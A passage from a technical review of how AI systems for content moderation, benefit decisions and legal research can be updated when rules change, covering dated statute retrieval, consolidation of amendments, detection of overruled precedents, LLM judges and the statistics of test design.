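CaseLaw barely declined, while the fine-tuned model lost about 12 points of precision. But neither the paper nor its appendix states whether anyone retrained that model on the revised labels.

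Nobody seems to have updated the fine-tuned model. Its recall fell by 11.0 points, almost the same as the 11.1-point fall for the model with fixed examples, which definitely kept its old labels. A rough calculation also supports this. If average recall is treated as overall accuracy and the affected posts were no harder than the rest, a model that was right 76.6% of the time and then stayed the same would still be right on 76.6% of the unaffected posts. These make up 80% of the total, which gives 61.3%. The model might also gain up to 4.7 points from affected posts it used to get wrong, for a maximum of 66.0%. The reported figure of 65.6% is within this range.

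If the fine-tuned model did keep its old labels, the experiment shows only that a corrected system beats an uncorrected one, not that a case library adapts better than retraining. CaseLaw had new labels for roughly 8,000 of its 40,000 stored cases, assuming the changes were spread evenly. A fairer comparison would retrain the classifier on those same labels and record how long each update took.

Class-RAG, a 2024 system, retrieves examples from an editable library and passes them to a fine-tuned classifier, which makes the decision. Its precision fell by 13.5 points, but this is evidence about the design only if the researchers had updated the library. In that case, the loss suggests that the classifier kept following its old training despite the new examples.

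CaseLaw led Class-RAG by about five points under the original policy, and that lead is easier to interpret because no labels had changed yet. For the revised policy, Lu and colleagues give no separate scores for the affected posts, which should number about 1,000 of the 5,000 in the test set. Those scores would show most directly whether the systems applied the new exemptions.

With the library, an institution doesn't have to train and release a new model, but moderators still have to find and relabel the affected cases. CaseLaw keeps a record of these revisions. A benefit agency could use such a record to restore its June labels when it reviews an appeal in a June case, although nobody has tested this.

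### One model to describe, another to judge

In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) use two models at Meta to detect ads that lead to a web page offering something different from what the ad promised. A content model writes one summary of the ad and one of the page. A policy model then reads both summaries and the policy, without access to the original images or video, and decides whether the ad is misleading.

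The aim is to avoid retraining a full image-and-video classifier whenever a policy changes. The researchers write that retraining typically takes weeks, including collecting and labelling data, but they give no measurements for this. They also don't report how long it takes to update their own system.

The training set had about 120,000 ads, most of them labelled by a larger model, and the test set had about 2,000 ads with labels corrected by experts. The table shows F1 scores for honest and misleading ads on a scale of 0 to 100.

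| System | Honest ads | Misleading ads |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model with the policy in its prompt | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| One model trained on the whole task | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Two untrained models | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Two models, only the policy model trained | 74.2 | 92.5 |
| Two models, both trained | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Both trained, no real misleading ads | 78.2 | 93.6 |

"Untrained" here means without extra training for this task. Splitting the work between two models made little difference by itself, but training only the policy model made the pair perform about as well as a single trained model.

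The best version also trained the content model, rewarding it when its summary led the policy model to the correct verdict. This raised accuracy but fitted the content model to the current policy. A summary that helps detect misleading offers may leave out a detail that is decisive under next year's policy. If the housing agency's content model had learned to report only income and household size, a new limit on savings would require changes to both models.

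NoteCap has the same risk because it selects the passages that seem most relevant to moderation. Its test used a policy revision that added exemptions within one subject, so it didn't show whether the same descriptions would work for a completely different rule.

The last row of the table is useful for new bans, which come into force before anyone has labelled a violation. For that version, another model wrote summaries of imaginary misleading pages to pair with honest ads. The resulting system did almost as well as the one trained on real violations. Writing a few sentences about a deceptive page is much easier than producing a convincing deceptive video. The institution still needs reliable examples of what the new rule allows.

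Ahmed and colleagues tested one task under one policy, so they did not measure adaptation to a rule change. The policy model still needs training to perform well, although the training uses only text. The researchers used the same large model for every role and left the savings from a smaller policy model for later work.

### Letting a program apply the rule

A program can replace the policy model when the rule is precise enough. The housing agency's model would read an application and report the income, the household type and the governing date. A few lines of code would then make the decision:

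grant if income < limit(date)

limit(date) = 2,000 before 1 July, and 1,700 from 1 July

A household earning 1,850 is refused in October but wins its appeal from June. If the program also contains the provisions for large families, disabled applicants and the heating allowance, lowering the ordinary limit automatically carries through to every decision that depends on it. Weight editing handled those consequences poorly. According to *CoPE*, security teams already write access rules in a form that software can enforce, and researchers have begun to limit what AI agents may do in the same way.

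Song and colleagues used rule code to label the images for their benchmark and training data. Three models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and the majority answer was recorded. A program then applied the rules in force and marked an image as banned if any rule banned it. When a verdict changed between two policies, the researchers could trace the change to a particular line of the rule code, because the recorded facts were the same.

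The three models all agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 facts, but they could all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove a fact correct. When people judged the test images without seeing the labels, their verdicts matched the program's in 88% to 90% of cases. The mismatches could come from wrong facts, unclear rules or human error. Song and colleagues used the program only to create labels, and their finished model takes the policy as text, so they did not test code that decides live cases.

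Code that applies a rule perfectly can still give the wrong result when the facts are wrong. The benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital had six conditions. If a model found each of the six facts correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right for only 94% of applicants. Many of those mistakes, such as recording an income of 900 as 950, would not change the decision, but recording a monthly income as a weekly one could.

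Someone also has to translate the statute into code, and a misreading would affect every applicant in the same way. But staff could find and correct the faulty line, which they can't do with a weight in a neural network. A phrase such as "exceptional hardship" has no obvious translation into code, so the program could decide applications that depend only on income and send every claim of hardship to a caseworker.

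## Can a system look up the law in force on the right date?

The housing program in the previous section works because someone wrote down both income limits and the day one replaced the other. A whole statute book is far too large to turn into code this way. A system can instead use dated retrieval, which means storing every version of every provision as text, with the dates it was in force, and looking up the right version for each case.

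For the household that earns 1,850 and appeals against a refusal from June, it takes four steps:

1. The system extracts the date that determines the governing version, here the date of the June decision.
2. It drops every text that was not in force on that day, including the version with the limit of 1,700, which took effect on 1 July.
3. It searches the remaining texts for the provisions that matter to the case.
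4. A language model reads those provisions together with the appeal and answers from them.

The second step has to come before the model answers, because the old and new versions of the section differ by only one number, so a search for similar text could return either. Staff can update the system weeks in advance by adding the new version and entering 30 June as the last day of the old one.

The last step can fail even when the model has been given the right text. *BLT* (2023) describes a test in which models received a section of US federal law with one small but important change and had to return the changed passage. In 1,000 attempts, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 returned the original wording 17 times, presumably from memory. The error was rare, and that model is now several generations old.

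### 312 questions from German law

Prior and colleagues tested dated retrieval on the benchmark that contains the tenant's email and the police blood test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions based on changes to six German statutes, which range from civil law to income tax. A lawyer and two senior law students accepted 312 of them. They rejected questions that had the same answer before and after the change or that contained legal errors.

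The questions are of three types:

- 115 concern changes after 1 November 2024, which the two models that answered them could not have learned in training.
- 113 concern events that an older version of one provision governs.
- 84 need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

In one question of the third type, an auditor negligently approves a company's false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. At that time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so a system that used today's text would wrongly award the full loss.

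The models answered from memory, with web search, and with two forms of dated retrieval. Both forms find the date with a simple text pattern and ask the model which statute applies. One then fetches the passages closest in meaning to the question, while the other lets the model choose from the statute's table of contents. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of answers with the right outcome, then the percentage that applied the right version of the statute.

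| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Dated, by meaning | Dated, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
| Recent change | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 | 83 / 71 |
| Older version | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| Older version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
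| Older version | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
| Several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

Dated retrieval gave the best outcomes for every model and every type of question, but the legal reasoning was weaker than the outcomes. With dated retrieval, only 46% to 51% of answers on recent changes got full marks for reasoning, and only 7% to 37% of answers to questions with several provisions did. Another language model marked the answers. A legal expert who marked 192 of them agreed closely with the model on outcomes, but less on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

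With the same database, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on about 80% of the single-provision questions about older law, while DeepSeek v3.2 did so on 44% to 50%. Some of that gap may come from the search, because each model had to name the statute on its own.

The test conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote the questions from the same collection of statutes that the system searched, so the right text was always available. The questions also state their dates plainly. A real case file contains the dates of letters, hearings and applications, and a text pattern can't identify the one that matters. In the German blood test cases, for instance, the date of the facts was the wrong one for deciding whether a court could use the test result.

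### A right outcome under the wrong law

Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right on 46 of the 115 questions about recent changes, but got full marks for the version of the law on only 16. At least 30 of its right outcomes therefore came without a fully correct version. None of its answers got full marks for reasoning.

Prior and colleagues explain that many of the questions have only two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time. The tenant's objection is either valid or invalid. A model that failed to recall the old requirement of a signed letter would label the email valid, and that answer would be correct even though the model had no information about the amendment.

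The experts kept only questions whose answer had changed, so a model that remembered the old law perfectly would do much worse than one that guessed. Some of the 40% therefore probably comes from mistakes that happened to cancel out. An agency that checked only outcomes could mistake this luck for a successful update.

Questions with numerical answers are harder to get right by accident. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a benchmark on French tax law, includes a question about the standard corporate tax rate for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2018. The expected answer is 33.333%, and the benchmark also checks whether the system retrieved the version of the law that applied.

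The models rarely warned that their knowledge might be out of date. They had instructions to decline when they had too little information. When they had to rely on memory for the recent changes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

### Why open web search did worse

Web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's share of correct outcomes on recent changes from 24% to 63%, but raised ChatGPT-5.1's only from 40% to 47%. Both models chose whether to search, so ChatGPT-5.1 may often have relied on its memory.

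Prior and colleagues split the questions by the date of the events, at 30 October 2014. Models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the more recent half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other set-ups showed no significant difference between the halves. The researchers think search engines favour recent pages and so return today's statute when an older version applies.

Another likely reason is that old versions of laws are hard to find online. Germany has no official archive of past versions, and the private website that supplied the texts for the benchmark has them only from about 2006, while the oldest question concerns events in 2005. Better search queries would not help with texts that are not on the open web.

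### What the date filter adds

Prior and colleagues also ran part of the test without the date filter, so the system could retrieve any version. They report a "substantial drop in accuracy" but give no figure.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues made a similar comparison on the Thai benchmark, letting 13 open-weight models search either today's statute book or the one in force on the day of each decision. The test software set the date, so a model could not choose the wrong one. The table shows how many points the models gained from using the law in force on the decision date instead of today's, on the bar examination's scale of 0 to 10. The last column comes from the experiment described earlier, in which the models received the sections directly.

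| Law the court had applied | Gain when models searched | Gain when models received the sections |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Amended since | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Repealed | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Searching recovered only part of the possible gain because it often missed the relevant sections. Searches of the dated statute book found the sections cited by the court 48% of the time, compared with 40% for today's. Muse Glimmer 30B, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law, while models that never searched gained nothing.

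The newest models search much better. On a separate set of 500 cases, the five best scored within 0.4 points of what they scored when given the court's sections. They lose most of their remaining points in applying the law to the facts. GPT-6.1 Sol scored half a point less than the top-ranked Claude Fable 5.1 but cost about 13 cents per case, a ninth as much.

The Thai software filters by the date of the decision. But in some of the cases, the court applied a law that the legislature had repealed before the ruling. A filter that used only the decision date would hide that law, just as it would hide the June limit from the panel that hears the housing appeal in September.

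### Training a search agent to use dates

A search agent writes its own queries and searches several times before it answers. It can leave the date out of those queries. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained LegalSearch-R1, an agent with 7 billion weights, to include the date.

The agent can search the web, read web pages and query a database of 16 Chinese statutes. The database holds every past version of each article, with the period in which it was in force. When a query arrives, another language model extracts the date, and the system drops all other versions. Three searches then rank the remaining articles by exact keywords, by meaning and by shared words. The system combines the ranks:

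score = 3 / (60 + keyword rank) + 2 / (60 + meaning rank) + 1 / (60 + shared-word rank)

An article that ranks first on keywords, fifth on meaning and tenth on shared words scores 3/61 + 2/65 + 1/70, or about 0.094. Exact keyword matches count most, which helps when a query names an article number. But the date filter works only if the agent puts a date in its query.

The training uses reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each question several times, a program marks the final answers right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. The agent gets no separate reward for mentioning a date. It still learned to do so, because 2,104 of the 3,584 training questions named a year and using the wrong version of the law often led to a wrong answer. On the main test, it made 502 search queries with a date. Comparable agents trained on the same legal questions made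 between 97 and 227.

One test case was an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. Under the law at that time, an audio-recorded will could not override a notarised one. The agent found on the web that the 2021 Civil Code had changed this rule, then looked up the older law in the database and applied it. The other systems applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite result.

LegalSearch-R1 gained most in reciting an article as it stood in a given year, scoring 96.7 out of 100, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that answered from memory. This gap mostly shows how useful the database is. Across all seven tasks in the main test, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 50.6. Without the recitation task, the averages are 49.1 and 48.4. That is a good result for a much smaller model, but access to the exact old text did not put the agent clearly ahead at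 deciding cases.

An institution that already records the governing date could pass it straight to the filter, as the Thai software does, instead of relying on an agent to mention it. A trained agent is more useful when the date is hard to find or when nobody knows yet that the law has changed.

### Who keeps the dated texts?

All these systems depend on a correct record of which text applied when, but legislatures rarely publish one. An amending act usually contains instructions, such as to replace "3,000" with "5,000", and someone has to merge them into the existing statute, which lawyers call consolidation. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) explains that French officials do this by hand and that the merged text has no legal force. Only the original act and its amendments are authentic.

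Consolidation can take a long time. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Germany's telecommunications privacy act. A version that took effect on 14 May 2024 was still missing from the government's website on 30 July 2025. The paper also describes a court that relied on outdated law. In October 2019, judges in Baden-Württemberg banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. They applied old noise limits, which a revised regulation had raised by five decibels two years earlier.

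Dated retrieval would repeat such a mistake in every similar case. If nobody entered the July amendment to the housing grant, the limit of 2,000 would still be marked as in force. The filter would accept it, and the October applicant would get a grant that cited the wrong text. A reviewer who relied on the same record would miss the error.

### Can a language model merge the amendments?

The same researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to apply amendments to four German codes. They compared 908 changed sections with the text on the official website and counted a result as exact only if every character matched, apart from spaces. In a second test, the model applied an average of 2.8 amendments to the same section, one after another.

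| Code | Exact after one amendment | Exact after a chain of amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 76% | 29% |
| Civil Code | 59% | 56% |
| Commercial Code | 53% | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 30% | 2% |
| All four | 50% | 21% |

There were only 117 chains, nine of them in the Civil Code. The drop is roughly as large as repeated errors would produce. If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, about 15% of the chains would end with an exact text. An early error can also make a later amendment impossible to apply, because the words it replaces are no longer in the text.

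Standard measures of text similarity gave average scores of about 88 to 98 out of 100 across the two tests. They hide errors that matter in law, since a section in which "may" has become "must" is still almost identical to the correct one. A legal expert therefore reviewed 100 of the inexact texts:

- 27 had at most a minimal legal effect.
- 24 had a limited or technical effect.
- 36 changed the substance of the section.
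- 12 made a major change or affected important rights.

(These figures add up to 99.) If the sample is typical, about a quarter of all the merged sections would have changed the substance of the law. Most of the errors would be easy to correct, but someone would first have to find them by checking the text against the amendments.

Some of the errors come from the source files rather than the language model. The researchers extracted the amendments from multi-column PDFs, which garbled some of the text, especially for the Income Tax Act. They also describe a Japanese system from 2008 that used only 16 text patterns and reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files. A Greek system that worked from PDFs started at 37.1% and reached 59.4% after manual corrections. Publishing amendments in a structured format might therefore help as much as using a better model. Current models are also far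 stronger than GPT-4.1-mini and could be much more accurate on this task.

### Does anyone notice when a precedent falls?

Precedents have no amending act to mark a change. A later court states somewhere in a long opinion that it no longer follows an earlier case, and someone has to read the opinion and record the change. Commercial publishers employ editors to do this. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two studies that found the publishers' services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of the negative treatment.

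*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether language models could read a court decision and name every case it overruled. The test used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%.

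Some answers were incomplete. For example, one model named only one of the two earlier decisions that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. In other answers, the model picked a case that the court had only cited, or invented one. GPT-5 was right for 82% of the decisions since 1954 but only 35% of the 17 oldest, which date from before 1882.

The models still made mistakes when the question named the earlier case. They were asked whether one decision had overruled another, which it had in every example. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly answered "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42% of the time, mainly because it answered "unknown" 131 times.

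Keeping a real record would be harder in one respect, because most new decisions overrule nothing. Every decision in the test overruled an earlier one, and the question told the model so. A model that wrongly reported an overruling would remove a valid precedent from the record, and the researchers did not measure how often that would happen. Newer models have improved greatly on other legal tasks, but there seem to be no published results for them on this test.

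Demir and Canbaz test a task closer to an editor's daily work, though with models of the same generation. Their 239 examples include cases that a later court criticised, limited or distinguished, as well as cases it overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right category out of five for 79.1% of the examples. It recognised 21 of the 30 precedents that had lost their force, so a system that relied on it would keep the other nine in use. It also wrongly classed four other precedents as invalid.

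### Searching for what replaced a case

A system can miss an overruling even when it has a complete record of them. An ordinary search returns the texts most similar to the question, and a question about an old case usually resembles that case more than the decision that overruled it. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, proposes first finding the relevant documents, then searching for anything that replaced them.

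In Bacellar's notation, A is the set of documents from the first stage. The set cl(A) also includes every document that replaced one of them. The result, front(cl(A)), keeps only the documents that no other document in the set replaced. If the first stage finds *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, the second stage adds *Dobbs* (2022), which overruled it, and only *Dobbs* remains.

A search met Bacellar's standard if its results supported the right answer and included the replacement for any outdated document they contained. On pairs of Supreme Court decisions, the share of searches that met this standard rose from 17% with ordinary similarity search to 93% with two-stage search. On US drug records, it rose from 6% to 77%. In a similar test on software flaws, a language model wrongly answered that a flaw had no fix in 39% of the cases where one existed with ordinary search, and in 16%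 with two-stage search.

The method needs changes before a court or agency could use it for older events. It always selects the latest document, so it would return the new income limit for the June appeal unless a date filter removed that text first. Bacellar's theory also assumes that the list of which document replaced which is known and fixed. But in the logic of Di Florio and colleagues, adding one missing ruling can restore a case that the record had marked as invalid, so the list has to change.

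Some developers avoid the problem by leaving court decisions out of the search. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for US defence lawyers and notes that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal. Because the developers could not reliably tell which decisions were still valid, the tool instead searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases.

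## How can one check that an update took hold?

Suppose the housing agency has retrained its model, edited it, or given it the new rule or dated texts to read. Before 1 July, the agency wants to know whether the system applies the limit of 1,700. A test on ordinary applications can't show this, because a model without the update also gets 90% of them right. The agency needs test cases that distinguish a successful update from the various kinds of failed ones.

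### Four groups of test cases

| Group | Example | Correct decision | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected cases | Income 1,850, October application | Refuse | The old limit is still in use |
| Unaffected cases | Income 1,200; disabled applicant earning 2,100 | Grant, as before | The update damaged something else |
| Cases either side of the new limit | Incomes 1,699 and 1,700, October applications | Grant the first, refuse the second | The limit moved to the wrong place |
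| Cases under the old date | Income 1,850, appeal from June | Grant | The new limit applies to older events |

Each group needs its own score. The next table shows how five models would score, assuming that incomes in the affected and old-date groups are spread evenly between the two limits, and that half of the unaffected cases and half of those near the limit should get a grant.

| Model | All October applications | Affected | Unaffected | Near the limit | Old date |
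|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Limit set at 1,850 | 95% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Applies 1,700 to every date | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses everyone | 55% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Applies the limit for the governing date | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that refuses everyone gets every affected case right, and a model that applies the 1,700 figure to all dates shows no errors until it has to handle an appeal.

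Steging and colleagues built tests of this kind for their pensioners' benefit and for Dutch tort law. They compare the tests to unit tests, which programmers use to check one component of a program at a time. Their tort law results show why a group should contain enough cases of each outcome. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests, and 91% to 94% on 128 cases that depended only on whether the harmful act could be attributed to the defendant. But in 112 of those 128 cases, the correct answer was that the defendant had to pay. The largest network usually gave that answer in the other 16 cases too, where it was wrong.

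The same paper shows how to find a misplaced limit. In the 1993 study that Steging and colleagues repeated, some networks scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests but put the pension age at 45 for women instead of 60, and at 50 for men instead of 65. Plotting the output against age revealed the error. The housing agency could run one application 501 times, once with each whole-number income from 1,600 to 2,100, and note where the decision changes.

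### Changing only the income or only the date

A paired test consists of two cases that differ only in the feature or date that determines whether the rule change applies. The model passes only if it gets both right.

| What differs | First case | Second case | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,699, October | 1,700, October | Grant, refuse |
| Date | 1,850, June | 1,850, October | Grant, refuse |
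| Date | 1,500, June | 1,500, October | Grant, grant |

A model that ignores the date gives the same answer to both cases in the middle row, so it fails the pair. Guessing at random gets half of single cases right but only a quarter of pairs. When a model fails, staff also know where to look, because the two files differ only in the date. They have to change the date consistently, though, because a file with an October application form and a June decision letter would instead test how the model handles contradictions.

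Pairs of test cases can also help when nobody knows the correct answer. Working out the exact tax for a test case often requires interpreting the statute, so Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, test US tax software by comparing taxpayers. For example, a blind taxpayer should never owe more than an otherwise identical sighted one, because blind people get a larger deduction. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

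Comparisons like this miss errors that don't change the direction of the difference. In the paper's example, a single person with a taxable income of $20,000 owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12% to everything computes $2,400, but it passes because it still computes more tax for higher incomes. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore add tests with three incomes around a threshold. For example, if the rate rises from 12% to 22% at $40,525, the tax should rise by 12 cents per extra dollar between incomes of $35,000 and $40,525, and by about 18 cents on average between $35,000 and $48,000. A program with a flat rate fails because its tax rises by the same amount per dollar in both ranges.

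A housing model that still applies the old income limit would also pass a test that only checks whether a lower income ever turns a grant into a refusal, because both the old and new limits favour lower incomes. To detect a stale model, the test has to use a pair of incomes on either side of the new limit, such as 1,699 and 1,700.

### How many test cases are enough?

A random sample of 300 October applications contains only about 30 cases affected by the rule change, so a model that still applies the old rules to every case scores 90%. An agency that sets an accuracy requirement, as Nevada has for its appeals system, should also set one for the affected cases.

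Now suppose the updated model gets all 30 right. If its true error rate on affected cases is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Affected cases, all answered correctly | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence | Random applications needed to find them |
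|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10,000 |

The agency takes six months to process ten thousand applications, so it should deliberately select test cases that the rule change affects. It can use old applications relabelled under the new rules, as long as the model was not trained on them.

Even a perfect score on 300 affected cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, or 20 wrong decisions a year out of 2,000. One error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does the same calculation for safety tests that try to provoke harmful output. If none of 520 prompts succeeds, the harmful rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output in such a test.

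The usual formula for error bars wrongly gives a margin of error of zero for a perfect score, because it relies on the spread of the scores and there is none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The calculation above is the zero-error case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, one of the alternatives the paper examines.

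The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The test cases resemble the affected cases that the model will meet. Three hundred neatly typed forms provide no evidence about handwritten ones.
- The cases are independent. One application copied 300 times, with incomes from 1,700 to 1,999, is closer to a single case than to 300.
- The recorded correct decisions really are correct.
- Nobody has used the test cases to choose or adjust the model.

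A perfect score is also weaker evidence if the agency tested several models to get it. Suppose the agency tests ten candidate models, each with a true error rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 cases. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40%.

### Why the right outcome is not enough

A model may refuse a household earning 1,850 because it misread the address, and that refusal counts as correct even if the model still uses the old limit. The German benchmark showed that a model can also reach the right outcome under the wrong version of the law. For systems that give reasons, testers should therefore check that each answer cites the limit of 1,700 and its effective date.

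Testers should also reword the cases. *CRANE* (2026) examined edits to a model that answers questions about pictures. One editing method, GRACE, stores new answers in a table and uses them only when the input matches exactly, so a different photograph of the same subject brought back the old answer. An edited housing model could similarly return to its old answer when an applicant writes "I take home 425 a week".

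Long files need a separate test, because a mention of the old rule can undo an edit. The agency's test files should include old award letters that mention 2,000, and the position of these letters should vary from file to file.

The new limit must also work with the separate limits for large families and disabled applicants. Testing all three limits under both dates, above and below the limit, with and without an old letter, and in two wordings gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Six cases of each, 288 in total, are enough to catch a combination that fails every time but not a rare error, since six correct answers in a row only put the error rate below 39%.

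### Can a language model do the checking?

Reading the reasons in hundreds of decisions takes time, so an agency might have a second language model do it. Shah and colleagues tested how well four language models detect when an answer cites a replaced document. They used internet standards called Requests for Comments (RFCs) because the publisher keeps an exact record of which RFC replaced which.

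The test covered 48 replacements. Every question asked which document specified a certain subject on a certain date, and came with an answer for the judge to check. There were four kinds of answer:

| Answer cites | Correct? | Mistake it exposes in a judge |
|---|---|---|
| A replaced RFC, after its replacement | No | Missing an outdated citation |
| The RFC that replaced it, on the same date | Yes | Objecting to a current document |
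| The replaced RFC, on a date before its replacement | Yes | Objecting to old documents whatever the date |
| An older RFC that a newer one updated without replacing | Yes | Treating every newer document as a replacement |

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and the newer RFC. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. A judge got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it gave replacement as the reason.

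When given a line from the correct record, three judges caught all 48 outdated citations and the fourth caught 47. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48, so we can learn little about the judges from this result. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

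| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record, even though it had the same texts. The judges raised no objection to most of the citations they missed. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not clearly help. When the record was labelled as unverified or came with a warning about gaps, three judges caught most of the citations that the faulty record had made them miss. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but not for Claude, for which the faulty record had added only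 eight misses.

The false alarms came back too. These are the numbers of updated but still valid RFCs, out of 48, that each judge wrongly flagged as outdated:

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For these documents the record was right, so a judge that weighed the record against the texts had no reason to raise more alarms after a warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning made the judges switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts. When the researchers also let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

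Using the damaged record and the texts separately would have caught more of the 48 outdated citations than giving the judges both together. A lookup in the damaged record finds the 24 whose replacements it still lists. Adding those each judge caught among the other 24 from the texts alone brings the total to 47 for Gemini and GPT-5.5, 41 for Claude and 37 for Gemma. With both sources together, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude 33 each, and Gemma 23. Separate checks would also produce the six to nine false alarms in the "texts only" column, which a person could review.

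The sample is small, but a second random sample of 24 deletions, half of them also in the first, gave similar results. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0.

It is less clear how far the results apply to law, because in all these tests a new document replaced a whole old one, while many amendments change a single number. The judges also relied on resemblance, since every valid RFC they flagged as outdated had nearly the same title as the newer one. When the replacement had a different title, Gemma caught only two of 15 outdated citations and GPT-5.5 caught 13. Some false alarms were debatable, because the newer RFC described a new version of the same protocol. The three commercial judges have newer versions, which may do better.

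A checker, like the decision model, needs test cases that use the old date. In a pilot run, Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also wrongly flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same RFCs when they were still valid. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those 43 errors to five.

### Can an old rule survive beneath new answers?

A model may pass every test the agency runs and still revert to the old limit in an untested situation. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, looked for signs of this in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They edited 1,000 facts with each of three methods, then asked about them with an open question and with a prompt that listed the old and new answers and told the model to choose from its own memory.

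| Editing method | New answer to an open question | New answer chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit still worked, but models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer little more often than the unedited model did. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and take it as evidence that the old fact is still stored. But the edits may instead have damaged the ability to choose between options, since these models picked "uncertain" much more often than the original model did when the list included it.

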